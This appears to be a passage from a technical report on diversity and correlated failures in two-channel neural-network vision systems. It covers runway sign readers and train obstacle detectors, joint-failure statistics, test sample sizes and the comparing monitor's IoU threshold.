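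But choosing networks from different families does not guarantee that they will make different errors. SSD and YOLOv5n come from different families, yet they had the highest error overlap, at 15.8%. SSD and FCOS had the lowest, at 7.1%. RetinaNet and FCOS had an overlap of only 8.7%, although both use a ResNet-50 backbone. A team therefore learns more by measuring the error overlap of candidate pairs than by comparing their architectures.

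Nagao and Machida found that SSD and FCOS were both right in 67.8% of cases, compared with 76.8% for YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n. Although SSD and FCOS had half as many joint failures, using them with a comparing monitor would therefore reduce availability, because the system would produce fewer valid outputs.

Architecture also affects which disturbances reduce a network's accuracy. Rosales and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, after adding patterns such as lines and water drops. The lines reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 75.9% to 35.0%. ResNet152, which has more than twice as many weights, fell from 78.3% to 40.2%. Swin tiny, a transformer about the size of ResNet50, fell only from 81.3% to 55.3%. A transformer can relate distant parts of an image directly, while a convolutional network works mainly with nearby pixels. Both runway networks are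 convolutional, so replacing one with a transformer would probably make them more dissimilar than their present difference in layers and stages does.

Rosales and colleagues also tried to force networks to differ by training three ResNet50s together with a penalty for similar predictions. They compared these with a ResNet50, a transformer and a network found by automated design search, all trained independently. On images that a group of networks misclassified, they measured the spread of its three answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the greatest possible spread).

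The mixture scored 0.51 on ordinary photographs and 0.77 on images with lines, compared with 0.46 and 0.69 for the penalised ResNet50s. The penalty also did not make the group more accurate on disturbed images. Mixing architectures was thus a better way to create variety than applying a penalty to one architecture.

This kind of variety would help the runway system less, because that system has only two classes, whereas ImageNet has 1,000. If both networks misclassify an image, they must give the same wrong label, so the system needs networks that fail on different images.

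### How much different training data helps

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) give the most useful comparison of the different kinds of change. They compared 82 image classifiers with a standard ResNet-50. For the main analysis they kept only networks with ImageNet accuracies of 74% to 78%, so that differences in accuracy would not hide the effect of training. For each pair, they counted the images that exactly one network classified correctly.

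The last column below shows the approximate share of images that both networks got wrong, calculated from those counts and the networks' accuracies. If the networks failed independently, this share would be about 6% in every row.

| Change from the standard ResNet-50 | Second network | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights only | ResNet-50 | 8.5% | 19.4% |
| Training settings | ResNet-50 with heavy dropout | 10.6% | 19.2% |
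| Architecture | ViT-B/16, a transformer | 14.7% | 17.1% |
| Training objective | SimCLR | 12.8% | 17.6% |
| Data and objective | CLIP-S | 16.9% | 15.5% |
| Data and objective | ALIGN, without ImageNet training | 23.0% | 12.5% |

Retraining the same network from new random weights did little to make the two networks dissimilar. Changing the architecture helped somewhat, and using CLIP and ALIGN, which learned to match web images with their captions, helped most. Even so, the ALIGN pair failed together about twice as often as independent networks would.

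CLIP and ALIGN changed both the data and the training objective, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. More data of the same kind may not be enough to make the networks dissimilar. A transformer first trained on a larger version of ImageNet differed from ResNet-50 on 12.5% of images, compared with 14.7% for one trained only on ordinary ImageNet.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) isolates the effect of data more cleanly by comparing a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with one trained on Stylized-ImageNet. Stylized-ImageNet, described in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), is ImageNet with every picture repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The objects and labels stayed the same, but texture became a poor predictor of the label. The two ResNet-50s made less similar errors than a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16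 both trained on ordinary ImageNet. The tests used unusual images such as sketches and silhouettes, so the effect may be weaker on normal photographs.

For the runway system, this suggests that RSC-A4 may be more useful than RSC-A3. Moving from FlightGear to X-Plane changes the lighting and textures, much as repainting did, and makes it harder for both networks to learn the same accidental cue. But it adds no airport, type of weather or time of day that is missing from the common list.

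### Hidden links through pretraining and public data

Most teams build a detector by taking a network that someone else has already trained on a large public dataset (pretraining) and adjusting it on their own images, rather than starting from random weights. Both DarkNet-19 and ResNet50 are widely available with ImageNet weights. Dmitriev and colleagues do not report the starting weights of their networks. If both networks started with ImageNet weights, the channels shared a dataset before either developer collected any sign images.

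Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' figures suggest that such a link could matter. They tested ALIGN in its original form and again after training a new final layer on ImageNet. ResNet-50 also failed on about 51% of the images that the original version got wrong, and on about 72% of those that the retrained version got wrong. ALIGN's accuracy also increased from 75.5% to 84.7%, and the images it still got wrong were probably harder for any network, which would explain part of the rise. Still, training even one layer on shared data may have removed some of the difference that separate pretraining had provided.

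Shared weights can also cancel out the benefit of different architectures. Rosales and colleagues took eleven networks of different widths and depths from one large network whose parts had been trained together. They combined them in all 165 possible groups of three, and the gain in accuracy was below 0.04%.

Two teams that download the same public image collection also get the same labelling mistakes, even if they work separately. A requirement for independent datasets should therefore cover every dataset that influenced the weights, including those used by outside suppliers. Each team should record where its starting weights came from, which public images it added and who labelled them.

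### Code, processors and people

Different frameworks protect against software faults, such as a library that resizes boxes incorrectly. They do little about a network that has learned the wrong thing, because a correct program in either language will reproduce its mistake. They also protect less if they share underlying software. MATLAB and PyTorch can both use NVIDIA's library for neural-network calculations, so a bug there could affect both channels. Dmitriev and colleagues did not analyze how code would be generated for the aircraft. If a project later uses one tool to translate both networks into C, it loses much of the benefit of RSC-A5.

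Two processors of different design are unlikely to contain the same design fault, but they can still lose power together if they share a supply. Giving each its own supply removes that cause of failure but adds weight and wiring.

Separate developers are less likely to make the same mistake when setting up training, but they still work from common requirements. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites earlier research that found ambiguities and omissions in specifications to be an important source of shared faults. The teams could discuss the specification with each other to address this. Rosales and colleagues report that the designers of the Boeing 777's flight computers did so, but object that it sacrifices independence. As a compromise, both teams could send questions to a third person, who corrects the specification without passing on either team's design ideas.

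The two developers may also introduce the same bug if they use the same coding assistant to write their data-loading code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a check for shared faults in programs whose outputs are combined by voting. It divides the reliability gained by voting by the gain expected if the programs failed independently. A low ratio means that the programs share many faults.

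Separate verifiers help most if they also write separate tests. Two people who run the same test plan will both miss a condition that the plan omits. RSC-A4 also calls for separate test datasets, which make it less likely that both networks pass because of a fault in one dataset. The project also needs a common test set because it can count joint failures only on images that both networks have processed.

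### Different sensors and different principles

A second camera protects against a dirty lens or a broken sensor. It can also give the same network a different enough image to succeed where it failed on the first. Nagao and Machida tested this by placing simulated cameras 30 centimetres apart and running YOLOv8n on each. The network failed on both views in 15.5% of cases, compared with 19.4% for one camera. With five cameras, it failed on all views in 9.7% of cases, almost the same as the 9.6% for two different detectors sharing one camera.

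This comparison probably understates the value of extra cameras. The researchers scored every view against the objects visible from the centre camera, which put the other cameras at a disadvantage, and they did not test dirty lenses or broken cameras. But Wakigami, Machida and Phung-Duc (2023) note in *Reliability and Performance Evaluation of Two-input Machine Learning Systems* that additional inputs add expense and considerable processing.

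Fog can affect both networks' images if both use ordinary cameras. An infrared camera or a laser scanner responds differently to light and weather, although neither is immune to bad conditions. Different sensor types can also share blind spots. On the golf cart that Bloomfield and colleagues tested, the laser scanner was supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, but it missed an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly.

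The most radical option is for the second channel to recognise the sign in a different way. One channel could classify the whole sign while the other reads its characters. If low sun washed out the red background, the second channel might still read the runway number. The second channel could instead combine satellite positioning with an airport map to predict where the holding-position signs should be. Glare and fog would not affect this channel, but an outdated map or a position error would, so its mistakes would have little in common with those of a camera-based channel.

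A version that takes less work is to train one network on grey images, so that it cannot rely on colour. This should help only if the missing cue is important. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested a similar idea with eight models that predicted house prices, each lacking one input. Where models still shared the most informative inputs, such as location and income, their errors remained strongly correlated. Colour is probably among the most informative cues for telling red signs from yellow ones, so removing it could make the networks' errors less correlated, but it would probably also make the grey network less accurate and reduce availability.

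Even networks that use different cues can make the same mistakes. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) compared pairs of architectures on small photographs. Pairs that shared many learned features also shared many errors, while pairs that shared few features usually, but not always, shared fewer errors.

### Choosing with a limited budget

If a team has the published runway system and enough money for one large improvement and a few small ones, the large one should be real training photographs. Both channels need them, because a network trained only on simulated signs may often disagree with one trained on real signs, and the monitor would then inhibit many correct answers. The team should divide the airports between the channels, have different people label each set, and add night, low sun and other conditions missing from the common list. This addresses several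 shared weaknesses at once, and the experiments above give more support to changing the data than to most other changes.

Choosing the pair of networks by measurement is an improvement that takes little extra work. The team can train four or five available detectors, including a transformer, with starting weights from different public datasets where possible. It can then test every pair on photographs from an airport kept out of training, and select the pair with the fewest joint failures among those that meet the availability target. The differences between Nagao and Machida's pairs were large enough to make this worthwhile. The team can also include a grey-image version of one detector with little extra work, and reject it if it lowers availability too much.

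If money remains, a second camera should come next, preferably a type that works better in darkness or fog. Different processors and programming languages can come later, because established testing methods are better at finding faults in code and hardware than at finding mistakes in learned weights. This order is based on likely safety benefit, but a certification authority may still require every difference on which the reduced assurance level depends.

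The team should also reserve some of the budget to repeat the measurements, because retraining can change which images a network gets wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detected attacks in computer traffic, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. Yet it now misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test cases that it had previously classified correctly. In a two-channel system, some new errors could fall on images that the other network already gets wrong, so an update that improves one channel can still create new joint failures.

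## Measuring how often both networks fail together

Engineers need to know how often both networks are wrong on the same image when they choose between pairs of networks or check a pair after retraining. The networks' separate error rates do not determine this joint failure rate. If each network is wrong on 1% of images, the joint rate can range from zero, when they fail on no image in common, to 1%, when they fail on all the same images.

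When both networks fail, the error passes the monitor only if their outputs match. The rate of these agreed errors cannot exceed the joint failure rate, and a useful measurement includes both rates.

### From two error rates to a joint failure rate

For a randomly chosen image, let X₁ be 1 if network 1 is wrong and 0 if it is right, and define X₂ in the same way for network 2. The averages of X₁ and X₂ are the error rates p₁ and p₂. The product X₁X₂ is 1 only when both networks are wrong, so its average is the joint failure rate. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Rearranging that definition gives

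P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + Cov(X₁, X₂)

If the networks fail independently, the covariance is zero and the joint failure rate is p₁p₂. Covariances are hard to interpret by themselves, so statisticians usually convert them to a correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones:

Cov(X₁, X₂) = ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each network is wrong on 1% of images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of images. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00297, and the joint failure rate is 0.0001 + 0.00297, or about 0.31%, which is about 31 times the independent rate. When one network is wrong, the other is also wrong about 31% of the time, instead of 1%.

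Lowering each network's error rate does not close this gap. When errors are rare, the covariance accounts for most of the joint failure rate, which is roughly ρ times the error rate. If each network's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and the correlation stays at 0.3, joint failures fall only tenfold, to 0.03%, whereas they would fall a hundredfold, to 0.0001%, if the networks failed independently.

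An error correlation of 0.3 is optimistic, judging by the image classifiers that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared. Their counts imply a correlation of about 0.76 for two ResNet-50s that differ only in their starting weights, 0.60 for a ResNet-50 and a transformer, and 0.37 for a ResNet-50 and ALIGN. But those networks misclassified about 24% of images, and the correlation could be quite different for networks that misclassify 1%.

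For agreed errors, the calculation needs one more factor:

P(agreed error) = P(both wrong) × P(outputs match, given both wrong)

If half of the joint failures in the example produced matching outputs, both networks would give the same wrong answer on about 0.15% of images. Bloomfield and colleagues point to character recognition research from the late 1990s, which found that the benefit of diverse channels depends both on how often they fail together and on how often their wrong outputs match. Few later studies measure how often the wrong outputs match.

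### Why hard images make failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled how separately developed programs fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. They imagined a large population of programs that different people could write from one specification. For each input x, the difficulty θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on it. For vision, the population would be all the networks that one training recipe could produce.

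Now pick two networks from the population at random. On any given image x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all images gives

P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average over images and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. The term (E[θ])² is the independent figure. A variance is never negative, so the average pair fails together at least as often as independence predicts, and the two rates are equal only if every image is equally hard.

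Suppose two networks each have a 0.1% chance of failing on an image from the easiest 90% and a 9.1% chance on one from the hardest 10%, and that their failures are independent within each group. Each network's average error rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 1%. Their joint failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091² = 0.083%, about eight times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent across all images. The joint rate is this high even though the correlation between their failures is only 0.07. The hardest 10% of images account for 99.9% of the joint failures.

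Eckhardt and Lee's main example is more severe. On about 99% of the inputs, every program succeeds, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails on 0.02% of inputs. From their figures, two programs would fail together on about 6 inputs in a million, roughly 145 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee calculated that majority voting would need 17 programs to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent.

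The model describes the average over many possible pairs, but an aircraft carries one particular pair. Eckhardt and Lee note that two specific programs can fail on entirely separate inputs even if programs in the population tend to fail together. The model therefore gives a reason to expect joint failures, but engineers still have to measure how often the pair they intend to use fails together.

Training, say, ten networks with the same recipe and counting how many fail on each image gives a direct estimate of its difficulty. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a measure for two-class problems that needs less computation. They use the network's score, where an input scoring close to 0 or 1 is probably easy and one scoring in between is probably hard. This works less well for overconfident networks, since an image that both networks misclassify with high confidence would look easy.

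Eckhardt and Lee also distinguished coincident errors with different outputs from those with identical outputs. They counted both kinds together because they assumed that the system had no safe state, so a detected failure would be as bad as an undetected one. A taxiing aircraft can stop, so it makes sense to count them separately.

### When two methods have different hard images

In 1989, as Baudry and Monperrus recount, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs that come from different development methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the joint failure rate becomes

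P(both wrong) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance now replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the images that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the pair fails together less often than two independent networks would. The glare and rain example in the previous section is an extreme case.

In a less extreme case, each method again fails on 9.1% of attempts for its hardest tenth of images and on 0.1% for the rest, but the hardest tenth may differ between the two methods.

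| Images hard for both methods | Joint failure rate | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the same images) | 0.083% | 8.3 times |
| 5% | 0.042% | 4.2 times |
| 1% (the overlap expected by chance) | 0.010% | Equal |
| None | 0.002% | One fifth |

Joint failures fall almost in proportion to the number of images that are hard for both networks. For the networks to fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, they must share fewer hard images than chance would produce. This is difficult to achieve when both use the same camera, because fog and darkness make images harder for both.

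Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared programs that people had submitted to an online programming contest with programs written by 14 language models. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed the same test. One task was to determine whether a factorial is divisible by a given number. For groups of programs with an average failure rate of 1 in 100,000 on this task, pairing a human program with a model's program cut failures by a factor of 407, compared with 212 for two human programs and 119 for two model programs. If the programs in a pair had failed independently, the factor would have been 100,000.

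In another task, some groups of mixed pairs failed together less often than independent programs would, a result Almeida and colleagues call rare. Different tests were hard for people and for commercial models. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, programs written by people failed about 43% of the time and those written by commercial models about 2.5%. Almeida and colleagues also warn that estimates for highly reliable groups can depend on a single remaining fault, which can inflate the apparent gain.

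### The Knight–Leveson experiment and its repetition

When Eckhardt and Lee published their model, they had little data on how difficulty varies. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* provided the best-known data soon afterwards. Engineers were already relying on the assumption that separately developed programs fail independently. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control system ran two programs and disconnected after a delay if their results differed by more than a set threshold. Swedish railways used a pair of programs that turned signals red when their results differed.

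The 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on one million random cases and compared each program's 241 results per case with those of a well-tested reference program. They recorded a failure if any of the 241 was wrong.

Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 cases, just under 1% of the million. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 if their failures had been independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Their tables show that an average pair failed together on 13 cases in the million, compared with 0.36 expected under independence. An average program failed on about 702 cases, so a pair was still about 54 times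 less likely to fail together than a single program was to fail.

The faults Knight and Leveson describe show that similar mistakes do not always make programs fail together. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as accurate as comparing the angles. This fault caused 71 to 206 failures per program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight cases. Two other programmers overlooked one way three points can lie on a straight line. As a result, one program failed on 231 cases and the other on 37, all of which were among the 231. Reading the code might have revealed that the mistakes were related, but only running the programs on the same cases showed how much the failures overlapped.

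The experiment counted every case on which two programs both failed, even if their errors differed. Each case had 241 results, and the two programs could get different ones wrong. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the task they had tested, but they recommended deferring use of the technique in systems where lives are at stake until more evidence was available.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents in place of students. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million random test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they failed independently. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, voting reduced the mean number of failures from 387 for a single program to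 131 for a group.

Those means can mislead because one program's 10,469 failures account for more than half of the single-program mean, and a vote easily removes a fault that only one program has. The typical program and the typical triple had no failures. Voting could not remove a widely shared fault, and the worst triples still failed on 419 cases. Many agents had drawn the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them, and 121 pairs of programs failed on exactly the same cases, including 81 pairs written in different programming languages. Programs that use the same wrong formula should also give the same wrong answer, so many of these joint failures were probably agreed errors.

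*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the reliability gain it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when the same model wrote all three.

These experiments establish that separate development does not ensure independent failure, but their ratios should not be applied to a pair of image networks, because all of them tested conventional programs. A program that uses the wrong formula fails on a definite set of inputs, and correcting the formula removes the failures. A network's errors depend on millions of weights, and blur or darkness can remove information that any network would need.

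### Measures for classifiers and object detectors

Researchers who combine image networks often use two measures, coverage of errors (Cov) and certainty of accurate prediction (Cer). For two classifiers, they are

Cov = 1 − (images that both get wrong) / (all images)

Cer = 1 − (images that at least one gets wrong) / (all images)

The joint failure rate is thus 1 − Cov, and Cer is the share of images that both networks get right. The difference, Cov − Cer, is the share that exactly one network gets right. A comparing monitor has to inhibit the output on those images, so a pair with a high Cov and a low Cer has few joint failures but poor availability.

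The measures are too coarse for detectors, because an image can contain many objects. In Nagao and Machida's example, both detectors find a person, only one finds a bicycle, and neither finds a dog. Both detectors have made an error somewhere in the image, so Cov and Cer are both zero. If each object is counted separately, at least one detector is right about two of the three, and both are right about one.

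They therefore proposed object-level versions, Cov_OD and Cer_OD. For each image, they list the true objects and all false detections by either network. They divide the number of errors that both networks make by the length of this list, average the result over all images, and subtract it from 1 to get Cov_OD. They calculate Cer_OD the same way, but count the errors that at least one network makes. The error overlaps given in the previous section for 21 pairs of detectors are values of 1 − Cov_OD.

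The measured overlap depends heavily on whether errors are counted by object or by image. YOLOv8n and RT-DETR shared 9.6% of errors by object, but both made at least one error on 29.0% of images. In Nagao and Machida's image-level figures, YOLOv8n was wrong on 31.1% of images, and RT-DETR's rate works out at 39.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 12.3% of images. The actual figure was 2.4 times as high, with a correlation of about 0.74. RT-DETR made an error on 93% of the images where YOLOv8n did.

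In some of those image-level joint failures, the two networks failed on different objects, and a monitor that compares boxes would detect many of these cases. For a sign reader, the most useful unit for counting failures is probably one sign on one approach, because the warning function has to get each of those right.

Cov_OD can also distort the ranking of pairs, because a false detection by only one network lengthens the list without adding a shared error. Suppose an image contains ten objects and both detectors miss the same two. With no false detections, the overlap is 2/10 = 20%. If one detector also draws ten boxes where there are no objects, the overlap falls to 2/20 = 10%, although the pair misses exactly the same objects. Some of the pairs with low overlap may therefore have scored better than they should have. Engineers can avoid this by dividing shared misses by the number of true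 objects and counting shared false detections separately.

Such a split would also bring the measure closer to measuring errors on which both detectors agree. Cov_OD combines missed objects with false detections, which affect a monitor differently. The monitor passes a false box if both detectors draw the same one with the same class, but if both miss a sign, the outcome depends on how the monitor treats two empty lists.

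Other evidence on image networks is more limited. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* trained several kinds of classifier on the same 2,000 small photographs and compared their errors on 500 others. Two convolutional networks had strongly correlated errors, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of simpler networks, decision-tree methods and logistic regression. This fits the idea that different methods find different images hard. However, the researchers deliberately left the models unoptimised, and weaker models make many mistakes that a working system would avoid. The errors that remain in a working system may be concentrated on images that are hard for every method.

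### The freight-train obstacle detector

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, tried to estimate the failure rate of a two-channel vision design. Their system detects obstacles ahead of an unstaffed freight train travelling at up to 120 kilometres per hour. The dangerous event is a report of "no obstacle" when there is one, and they tolerate at most one such event in ten million hours.

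One channel uses a neural network, and the other uses conventional image processing with no learning. Each has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. If either channel detects an obstacle, the system reports one, so an obstacle goes unreported only if both channels miss it (or the component that combines them fails). When both channels miss an obstacle, they give the same answer, "no obstacle", so every joint miss is also an agreed error.

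Their calculation depends on independence. Published failure rates suggested to them that neither channel would currently miss fewer than 2% of obstacles, and they used 4% as an example. Two independent channels would both miss 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%. The train meets an obstacle or degraded images twice a day in their model, so one two-channel module would fail about 13 times in 100,000 hours (the study prints 6, which does not match its own inputs). This is far too often. They therefore combine three modules, brake the train unless all three agree, and multiply again:

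(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

The result is about 300 times better than the limit, but a modest correlation would eliminate that margin. If the two channels in each module had an error correlation of 0.3, a module would miss 1.3% of obstacles. The complete system would then fail about 1.9 times in ten million hours, which is above the limit, even if the three modules were independent. Correlation between modules would be worse. The limit allows about 1.2 missed obstacles per million encounters, so misses from a single rare kind of obstacle that all six channels fail to detect could exceed it.

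To justify the multiplication, Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test. For each image, an existing explanation method maps the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. A χ² (chi-squared) test checks whether the two channels' maps are related by comparing the observed combinations with those that unrelated maps would produce. If the test finds a relationship, the engineers retrain the network on different data or change its structure. If it does not, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels miss obstacles independently.

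The test compares the pixels that the channels used, not the obstacles that they missed, so that conclusion does not follow. One channel might rely on an obstacle's outline and the other on its texture, and both could still miss a dark object at night. The Eckhardt–Lee model describes this situation, in which the channels work separately but the image is hard for both. The test could also raise a false alarm, because two channels that work well should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so their maps ought to be related.

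A χ² test on the failures themselves would be more relevant, using four counts: both right, only channel 1 wrong, only channel 2 wrong, and both wrong. But failing to find a relationship is weak evidence that none exists, especially when joint failures are rare. A common rule of thumb requires an expected count of at least five in every cell. If each channel is wrong on 1% of images, independent failures would coincide on about one image in 10,000, so the test would need about 50,000 images. With 1,000 images, the expected count is 0.1, and the test could provide very little evidence.

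Testing both networks on the same images can still expose dependence between their failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* gives a formula for programs that also applies to networks. If one network fails on F₁ of T images and the other on F₂, the expected number of joint failures under independence is F₁F₂/T. For 200 and 150 failures on 10,000 images, that number is 3. If the engineers find 40, they can rule out independence and use the measured joint failure rate of 0.4% instead of 0.03%, the product of the two networks' failure rates.

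Gleirscher and colleagues exclude bad weather when considering whether the two channels fail independently. They expect dense fog to produce images without recognisable shapes, and snow or a sandstorm to produce images resembling white noise. At least one channel should detect this and stop the train. Light fog is harder to exclude because it reduces contrast but leaves shapes in the image. Such an image may pass the image check, yet obstacles in it may be harder for both channels to detect. The researchers propose the independence test but report no results from it, so their final figure shows what the design could achieve if the channels were independent.

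### How many images are enough

The most direct evidence is a count of joint failures on images that represent the operating domain. If the true joint failure rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the rule from the start of the report. Zero joint failures in 30,000 images supports a rate below about 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

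Small test sets give much weaker bounds. The runway system's data table covers at least 552 tagged images. If a pair of networks had no joint failures on 552 representative images, the upper bound on their joint failure rate would be about 1 in 180, which is too weak to distinguish good pairs from bad ones. Two networks that are each wrong on 1% of images, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, would still have an 18% chance of showing no joint failures on a test set of that size.

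Each joint failure that does occur raises the number of images needed for the same claim:

| Joint failures found | Images needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |
| 10 | 170,000 |

A team should plan to test more than the minimum number of images. A pair with a true joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of having no joint failures in 30,000 images. Even a pair with a rate ten times lower would fail together at least once in about a quarter of such tests.

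The same arithmetic applies to agreed errors, which are counted separately. Suppose a pair makes ten joint failures on 170,000 images and none has matching outputs. The test then supports a joint failure rate below 1 in 10,000 and an agreed error rate below about 1 in 57,000. The agreed error rate depends on the monitor's tolerance, so if engineers later loosen the overlap threshold, they have to count the matches again.

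These figures assume that the images are independent, but video frames are not. A camera that takes 30 frames per second collects 30,000 in less than 17 minutes, but they may show only a few dozen signs. If both networks misread a sign in one frame, they will probably misread it in the next. The effective sample size is then closer to the number of separate approaches to a sign than to the number of frames. Nagao and Machida's 2,000 images per camera came from one driving scenario in one simulated town, so the differences between their pairs are less certain than if the images were independent. A bound calculated from simulated images also applies only to the simulator.

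Testing more hard images is a good way to find joint failures, but it does not replace a representative sample. In the earlier example, 1,000 images from the hard tenth would produce about eight joint failures, compared with fewer than one from 1,000 ordinary images. The extra failures help engineers compare pairs of networks and find common causes. To bound the overall rate, engineers still need many ordinary images, because these make up 90% of operation and even a very low joint failure rate among them could matter.

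To avoid large samples, Gleirscher and colleagues propose dividing obstacle images into classes whose images the network treats alike, then drawing images at random until every class has appeared. Further draws test whether there is another class that the network misses. But by the same 3/n rule, an unknown class that makes up 1 in 10,000 images needs about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of appearing. A kind of obstacle that is absent from the image database will never appear.

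To measure how often both networks give the same wrong answer, a team has to label images that the monitor passed, even though the networks will have classified nearly all of them correctly. Labelling is the main cost of large tests. Checking only the images on which the networks disagree would save money and reveal many individual errors, but it would miss every error on which they agree. Knight and Leveson describe the same shortcut in software testing, where engineers ran two programs on many cases and assumed that the output was correct whenever the programs agreed.

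## Choosing the rule by which the monitor accepts or rejects an output

The number of joint failures that the monitor accepts depends on its rule as well as on the two networks. In the runway system built by Dmitriev and colleagues, the monitor accepts YOLOv2's output if both networks return the same sign class and the IoU between their boxes reaches a threshold, and otherwise inhibits it.

### Comparing two boxes

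Suppose YOLOv2 returns a box that runs from pixel 50 to 80 horizontally and from 40 to 60 vertically, and Faster R-CNN returns one that runs from 56 to 92 and from 43 to 67. The overlap runs from the larger left edge to the smaller right edge, so it is 80 − 56 = 24 pixels wide. The same calculation with the top and bottom edges gives a height of 60 − 43 = 17 pixels.

Shared area = 24 × 17 = 408

Total area = (30 × 20) + (36 × 24) − 408 = 1,056

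IoU = 408 / 1,056 ≈ 0.386

The program must check that both differences are positive before it multiplies them. For two boxes that lie diagonally apart, both differences are negative, so their product would be positive, as it is for a real overlap.

The published threshold of 0.32 is loose. Two boxes of the same size, shifted sideways by a fraction s of their width, have an IoU of (1 − s)/(1 + s), so they still pass when s is 0.51. If one box lies inside the other, the IoU is the ratio of their areas, so the outer box can have three times the area of the inner one and still pass.

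A fixed IoU threshold is stricter for small signs. If two identical boxes are offset by 3 pixels sideways and 2 pixels down, their IoU is 0.68 when they measure 30 × 20 pixels but only 0.29 when they measure 9 × 6 pixels. *Evaluating object detector ensembles for improving the robustness of artifact detection* (Chavarrias-Solano, Garcia-Vega and colleagues, 2022) combined two detectors to find blemishes in endoscope images. Raising the IoU threshold left fewer detections and affected small objects most. A sign reader with a fixed threshold will therefore tend to lose distant signs first.

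### Reworking the published threshold

Dmitriev and colleagues measured the IoU between the two networks' boxes on the FlightGear test images and fitted a Beta distribution to the results. This is a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with a shape that depends on two numbers, α and β. The fit gave α = 5.88 and β = 3.01, from which the mean and standard deviation follow:

Mean = α / (α + β) ≈ 0.66

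Standard deviation = √(αβ / ((α + β)²(α + β + 1))) ≈ 0.15

The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.54, which is impossible because a quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.66 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.47. The paper's conclusion also calls the distribution normal, although a Beta curve with these parameters has a longer tail of low values. The Beta curve puts 1.8% of images below 0.32, while a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put 1.2% there.

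The fitted curve gives the share of box pairs that each threshold would reject:

| IoU threshold | Rejected on box overlap alone |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.1% |
| 0.32 | 1.8% |
| 0.39 | 4.8% |
| 0.50 | 15% |
| 0.60 | 33% |

Dmitriev and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.32 to keep availability above 95%. On box overlap alone, this threshold rejects only about 2%, while a threshold of about 0.39 would reject 5%. The two boxes in the example above would pass at 0.32 but fail at 0.39. The lower threshold may have been chosen to allow for images on which the classes differ or one network finds no sign, since these also reduce availability, but the paper does not explain the difference.

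The availability figure is less certain than the fitted curve suggests. The curve gives almost no weight to IoU values below 0.2, but the IoU is 0 whenever the two networks draw boxes around different things. The curve can therefore describe only pairs of boxes on roughly the same object. Few images support its lower tail. Even if all 552 tagged images had been in the test set, only about ten would have had an IoU below 0.32. The images also came from the simulator that supplied YOLOv2's training data, and the boxes may match less well on real photographs.

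A more serious problem is that the method ignores wrong outputs. Judged by availability alone, a lower threshold is always better, and a threshold of zero would give the most valid outputs. The distribution of overlaps would look almost the same whether the two networks made the same mistake on one image in a thousand or one in a million. The threshold of 0.32 may be a good choice, but the published evidence is not enough to show whether it is.

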